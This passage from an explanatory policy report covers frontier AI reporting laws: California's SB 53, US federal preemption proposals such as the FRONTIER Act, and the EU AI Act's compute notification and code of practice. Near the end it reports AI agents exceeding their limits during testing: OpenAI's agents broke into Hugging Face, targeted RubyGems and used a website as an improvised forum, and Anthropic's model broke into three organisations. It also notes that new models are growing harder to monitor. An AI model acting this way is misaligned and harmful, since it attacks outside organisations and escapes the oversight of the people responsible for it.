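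The dispute shows how SB 53 can help outsiders by giving them a published promise to compare with the company's conduct. It also shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules that bind them, since ambiguous wording makes a violation harder to prove. California's attorney general appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Companies may have complied, or the state may have too few people checking.

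California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider advice from industry, academics and others, and prefer definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. It can't change the definitions itself, so the legislature would have to approve any new threshold.

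## The effort to replace state reporting rules with a federal standard

Since 2025, AI companies, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws. The first attempts would have replaced those laws with almost nothing. Later ones would have imposed national reporting duties on developers, some stricter than the states'. None had become law by the start of December 2026, so the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI still stood.

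### How federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Even when Congress doesn't mention state laws, a court may infer preemption if a company can't obey both laws, if the state law obstructs the federal one, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

Congress can block state rules without putting federal ones in their place. When it deregulated airlines in 1978, it phased out federal control of fares and also barred states from setting their own. A weak federal rule can have a similar effect if it prevents states from requiring more, because companies then have to meet only the weaker requirement.

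Suppose a state gives developers 24 hours to report a serious incident and a federal law gives them 72. A developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that an intruder has copied a model's weights. If the federal law sets a floor, the developer must tell the state by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the federal government by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it sets a ceiling, the state's deadline has no force, and the developer can wait until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell anyone in government.

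### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specific to AI. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the moratorium would have replaced these laws with "essentially nothing". Under the House version, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged senators to keep the moratorium, the Financial Times reported, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. That March, OpenAI had suggested giving developers relief from state laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. This voluntary arrangement would have replaced existing state laws as well as preventing new ones.

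State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republicans circulated new preemption language that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

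### Executive Order 14365

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from any state whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In the same order, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt state laws, though Congress has probably not given the commission that power.

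A president can't repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. That is difficult for frontier reporting because no federal statute covers it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this objection at every stage. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement, which would not bind the courts, under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

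By late November the task force's work had not produced a court ruling. Colorado is the clearest case of a state changing its law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the 2024 law in 2025.

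The administration also lobbied state legislators directly. A frontier AI bill sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia died in the Utah Senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator.

### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said the request showed how urgent American leadership in AI was, but warned that an overly restrictive approach could face legal challenges. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

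On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also have displaced California's separate requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

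In return, developers would have faced national requirements for transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. IAPP's *A view from DC* called these requirements arguably stronger than the state laws, but noted that they relied on private audits and gave no agency the power to block releases.

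LawAI described the draft as a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted substantial duties for developers, while Trahan accepted preemption. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "disastrous". Republican Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

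### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft, and on 23 July they introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It has three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before:

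| Developer | Money test, over the previous three years | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier** | None | Public report with each new or substantially changed model; incident reports |
| **Large** | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration of owners and contacts |
| **Very large** | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

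The yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, much like the audit in Illinois. The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which none of the three state laws requires. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first.

Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The federal definition of an incident is broader than the states' and includes theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might therefore have been reportable, although the bill's definitions don't explain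 what "loss of control" means.

Violating the bill's reporting duties, for example by publishing a framework late, could cost a developer $1 million a day. But the reporting section doesn't require developers to give notice of a training run or say how much compute they used.

### What section 9(b) would take away

Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive.

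The July bill has federal equivalents for most of the duties in those three laws, and several of them are stricter. The greater loss would be to states' power to add requirements later. New York's new AI office, for example, can write rules requiring more reports. The bill would probably stop it from asking for compute figures or notice of training runs to monitor catastrophic risk, and wouldn't assign a federal agency to collect this information instead.

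The preemption also covers more companies than the duties do. A developer that stays below 10^26 operations would not have to report to the federal government, yet section 9(b) protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If it rose to 10^27, some developers would no longer have federal duties, and states could not impose their own.

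The bill could also leave a gap at the start. Large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework, but the bill does not delay preemption to match, so states might have to stop enforcing their framework rules up to a year before the federal rule took effect.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also objected that the preemption had no end date. The preemption in the June draft was broader but would have lasted only three years.

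### Trahan's change to a floor

On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make section 9(b) a floor, so state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. She promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, but had not released it by 29 November.

Which state rules survive would depend largely on the final text's method for comparing state and federal laws. If each duty is compared separately, the federal 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day deadline for most incidents, while a stricter rule elsewhere in California's law could survive. The comparison would be harder if a state required reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses. Each law would be stricter in one respect, and a court might have to decide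 whether the state's rule survives.

A federal floor could still reduce duplicate paperwork. For example, the July bill's incident-reporting rules are probably strict enough for California to accept in place of its own.

### The industry's case for one rulebook

Companies argue that complying with many different state laws is expensive and slows the spread of useful technology. CCIA made this argument in May 2026 when it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but the governor signed the bill.

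In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be additional tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of US output, so that added revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output.

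The estimate is also a poor guide to the value of the FRONTIER Act. Wagener considered state AI laws of every kind, and counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The bill would displace only a few laws on frontier developers, so it could probably produce only a small part of any savings.

The largest companies could afford separate state reports. If all 50 states required one, at $670,000 a year each (the deliberately high figure calculated earlier for the federal compute reports), the total would be $33.5 million a year. That would be about 1% of yearly AI spending for the smallest company in the bill's top tier and about 10% for the smallest in the middle tier, so the complaint is more serious for smaller developers. The three state laws share most of their definitions, which makes the current differences cheaper to manage than this example suggests.

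The industry's better arguments don't depend on cost. Every state office that holds confidential reports is another target for thieves. Engineers trying to contain an incident may have to explain the same facts to several authorities. And one state's rule for frontier models in effect applies to the whole country, because developers rarely build a separate model for each state.

### The case for keeping state laws

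Opponents of preemption argue that states act when Congress doesn't. Roll Call reported that Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement on the June draft that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. States have recently acted faster than Congress, with three passing frontier laws within ten months while Congress passed none.

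Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, proposed that a national standard "protect at least as much as it preempts". The moratorium clearly failed this test. The July bill comes much closer, and arguably meets the test if one counts only the duties states impose today.

If only a federal regulator can enforce a reporting rule, an administration that dislikes the rule can neglect it. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers. But if the US attorney general sues first, states can't bring their own case over the same violations while that one is pending. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could delay state lawsuits by filing a weak case.

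### Who backed which version

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would owe instead | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moratorium, 2025** | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Nothing | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic's chief executive, many state officials |
| **White House framework, March 2026** | Laws beyond a light national standard | Left to Congress | CCIA, with a warning about strict rules | EPIC |
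| **Great American AI Act, June 2026** | Laws on developing models, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports, outside verification | Six House members from both parties | Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Chip Roy |
| **FRONTIER Act, July 2026** | Frontier reporting and audit laws, permanently | Similar duties, with licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Fathom, Public Knowledge | Americans for Responsible Innovation, on several points |
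| **Trahan's revision, November 2026** | Only weaker rules in the same areas | Full text not yet published | Trahan | Not yet clear |

Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, and Public Knowledge is a consumer group. Trahan's office said Public Knowledge's support was "critical" for widening the coalition, according to Capitol Releases. In July, her office published praise for the bill from nine organisations, and CCIA was not among them.

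Proposals to preempt state AI laws now include much heavier obligations for companies than the moratorium did. Mainly the sponsors have agreed to these terms. The industry as a group has not, though individual companies have moved toward them. In 2025, OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws, and in 2026 it supported Illinois's compulsory audits. Microsoft now wants compulsory government testing.

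Besides uniform rules, the July bill offers developers a limit on the federal government's power to restrict their models. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but federal officials, including the president, would have no other way to restrict a model on that ground. Anthropic and OpenAI, which complained about the government's interventions in June, might value that limit, though officials could still act for other reasons.

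### The position in early December

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and neither chamber has voted on it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. A federal ceiling, which would bar stricter state rules, would need Democratic votes, but the party's lead sponsor has switched to supporting a floor, which would allow them. To become law, a floor would need the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to remove state laws, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

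## The EU's notification duty and its code of practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to tell the authorities how much computing they used to train a model. No US law requires this. The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). But much of the detail on safety is in a code of practice that companies helped shape and can decline to sign.

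### What providers must tell the Commission

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced ones. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to qualify unless its provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for it) persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, so a company can't be sure of avoiding the duties by training just under it. The threshold covers far more models than the American ones do. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, at least ten times as many as it knew of above 10^26 almost a year later.

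The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and must show that the model meets the threshold, in practice by giving a compute estimate. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which takes about 53 days to train, would pass the 10^25 threshold on about day 15. Even a company that noticed only then would have to notify the Commission by day 29, more than three weeks before training ended. A company that planned the run properly would know earlier, so its two weeks would start earlier.

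Providers must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request. The energy figure can serve as a rough check on the compute figure. At up to 700 watts each, the 16,000 chips in this example would use about 14 gigawatt-hours. A company that reported that much electricity but only a quarter of the operations might have trained inefficiently or undercounted the operations. The check doesn't work if the company estimated its energy use from its compute, which the Act allows when the real figure is unknown.

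Providers of these models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act defines such incidents mainly by their results, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It sets no deadline in days. The code of practice fills in this and other gaps:

| | What the Act requires | What the code adds |
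|---|---|---|
| **Notice of a large model** | Within two weeks | Nothing |
| **Compute and energy figures** | In the documentation, on request | A standard form |
| **Safety framework** | No specific document | Ready within four weeks of the notice, then sent to the AI Office within five business days |
| **Test results** | In the documentation, on request | A report on each model, normally by its release |
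| **Incident report** | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Until the EU has formal technical standards for these models, a provider can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act.

### US companies and the first drafts

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. It put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. When legislators began to add such rules in 2022, American developers tried to keep them light.

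Google DeepMind lobbied against classifying general-purpose models as high-risk, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, and Google wanted the rules to apply instead to companies that use a model for a particular purpose. Meta opposed strict duties and sought exemptions for open-source models. OpenAI argued that models like GPT-4 should face strict duties only if someone adapted them for specific purposes. The institute itself campaigned for the Act to cover these models, but OpenAI also put its position in writing. In a document it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which TIME published the following June, the company wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system".

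The companies got part of what they wanted, since general-purpose models did not become high-risk by default. Legislators had their own reasons to avoid that label, because the requirements for hiring software do not suit a model with thousands of uses. But in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. Providers would have had to register each one in a public EU database and disclose the computing power and time needed to train it.

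### The proposal by France, Germany and Italy

Parliament then had to agree on a text with the member states' governments. In a joint paper circulated in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules on foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have published model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails. The code would have carried no penalties at first, but if companies kept breaking it, the EU could have added penalties after studying what had gone wrong.

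This was an open attempt to forestall regulation, unusual because governments led it. France and Germany each had a national company in mind. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had become an adviser to the Paris start-up Mistral and held shares in it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products instead of models. Aleph Alpha, then Germany's best-known developer of language models, made a similar case in Berlin. Both companies feared compliance costs would hurt young European companies more than Google or Microsoft.

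A high threshold largely resolves that objection. The only model Mistral had released at the time had about 7 billion parameters. By the usual formula, training it would have required about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, 16 times as many as in the 400-billion-parameter example. Mistral planned larger models, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the strictest duties would not have applied to the product it was selling. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of Parliament suspected that Mistral, a supposed European champion, had been lobbying on behalf of Microsoft, an American company. Nobody has shown that Microsoft influenced Mistral's position.

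Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Its duties on large models are binding and carry fines, so the three governments lost on the main point. But the deal gave a code of practice a central role and dropped Parliament's public register of computing power. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but only officials receive the compute figures. The three-country paper probably contributed to these concessions, though confidentiality also suited the American companies and anyone worried about trade secrets.

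### Who wrote the code

Drafting began in September 2024. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, complained that these workshops gave the developers privileged access. There is a reasonable case for asking the companies that must carry out a measure whether it is feasible, but it would have been fairer to let others hear the answers and reply.

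The first two drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every provider must assess, but the third, in March 2025, made assessing it optional. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this changed what they had agreed. The final code has four compulsory risk categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Providers must still consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion in deciding.

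The final code kept a requirement for outside testing, which Google had objected to. Politico reported in February 2025 that the company considered the draft code a "step in the wrong direction". Independent evaluators must test a model unless it is about as safe as one already assessed, or the provider has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a loophole, because there are few such evaluators and developers help decide who gets access to their models.

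The US government also wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft. The code missed its May deadline and came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. None of this pressure could remove the two-week notice or the compute figures, because both are in the Act itself.

### Who signed and who refused

By 1 August 2025 more than 20 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after they had opposed binding rules. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that the copyright chapter went too far. The leading Chinese developers didn't sign.

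Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His objection that the code added to the law counts against the view that it simply weakened the law. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from notifying the Commission, keeping documentation or reporting incidents.

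### What the simplification package changed

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year suspension of parts of the Act, including the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those duties began on time. That November the Commission proposed a package of amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the final version, which the member states' governments approved in June 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and it kept the 10^25 threshold and the two-week notice. Industry therefore won a delay on rules that affect many ordinary businesses, but much less on those that affect a few large developers. The high-risk rules were easier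 to postpone because their technical standards weren't ready. The code for general-purpose models already existed, which removed one of the best arguments for delay.

### The first months of enforcement

For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require safety measures and restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Models released before August 2025 have a further year to comply, and the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) advised providers to work out which of their models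 the AI Office can already act on.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that some went to developers of the most advanced models. They covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor a model after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

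Under the incident-reporting duty, OpenAI notified the AI Office after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It did not report an episode in May in which, according to independent security researchers, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. It also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, but notes that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be.

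OpenAI may have been right that the RubyGems episode fell below the legal standard. But the company made that decision itself, and the Commission confirmed in September that it had received no formal report. Officials might never have had the chance to question the decision if outside researchers hadn't published their account.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for the companies to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose own model had broken into three organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarising Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules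 face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). In November the Commission said it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

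### The exemption for testing

The biggest legal obstacle is that the Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a company releases a model. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies that broadly. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may not be reportable.

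A company must tell the Commission that it is training a very large model, but under the exemption it may not have to report the incident if that model escapes from a test and attacks someone before release. The exemption makes sense for ordinary research, which rarely affects outsiders, but less so for an agent that has reached the internet.

The AI Office also has few people to argue these points. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), The Next Web reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, and the New York Times later reported about 40 in the AI safety unit. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

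### Whether the code weakened the duty

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that relying on industry to help write codes and standards, and giving providers wide discretion in applying them, could dilute the limits on AI agents. One example is that discrimination is no longer a compulsory category. The code also lets each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. It requires providers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. California, by contrast, makes large developers publish the frameworks themselves. Mistral, which signed the code, still had not published a safety framework as of June 2026.

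Some of the code is also vague. In October 2026 the Commission's publications office issued a report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), on how to interpret just one of the code's commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The report includes a checklist for the measure that most needed clarifying. A company could have used the ambiguity to do very little in the code's first year, but the guidance makes that excuse harder to use again.

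The evidence on the other side seems stronger. The code sets four deadlines in days for reporting incidents, while the Act sets none. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the Act contains relatively little about the malicious use of agents, while the code requires extensive safeguards against misuse and cyberattacks. The code has also begun to affect companies that didn't sign it. Mätzler, who represents providers and sees the AI Office's requests from their side, writes that the office now expects a provider either to sign or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way. If he is right, officials now measure all providers, including Meta, against the voluntary code.

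The code mostly made the notification duty workable. Legislators had already weakened the duty more seriously by dropping the public register of computing power and exempting testing before release. Lobbying probably contributed to the loss of the register. The testing exemption protects universities and small laboratories as well as frontier developers, and it would limit the AI Office even if the code were much stricter.

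The notification duty depends on honest reports from providers. According to Uuk, civil society groups and researchers warned in an open letter in November that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. One of the groups, The Future Society, employs two of the three people who wrote *Regulating AI Agents*, so the two criticisms aren't independent. But the RubyGems case supports them. In May, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* suggested that the office's first months of enforcement would determine whether providers treat the code as "a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture". By early December the office had asked many questions but announced no fines.
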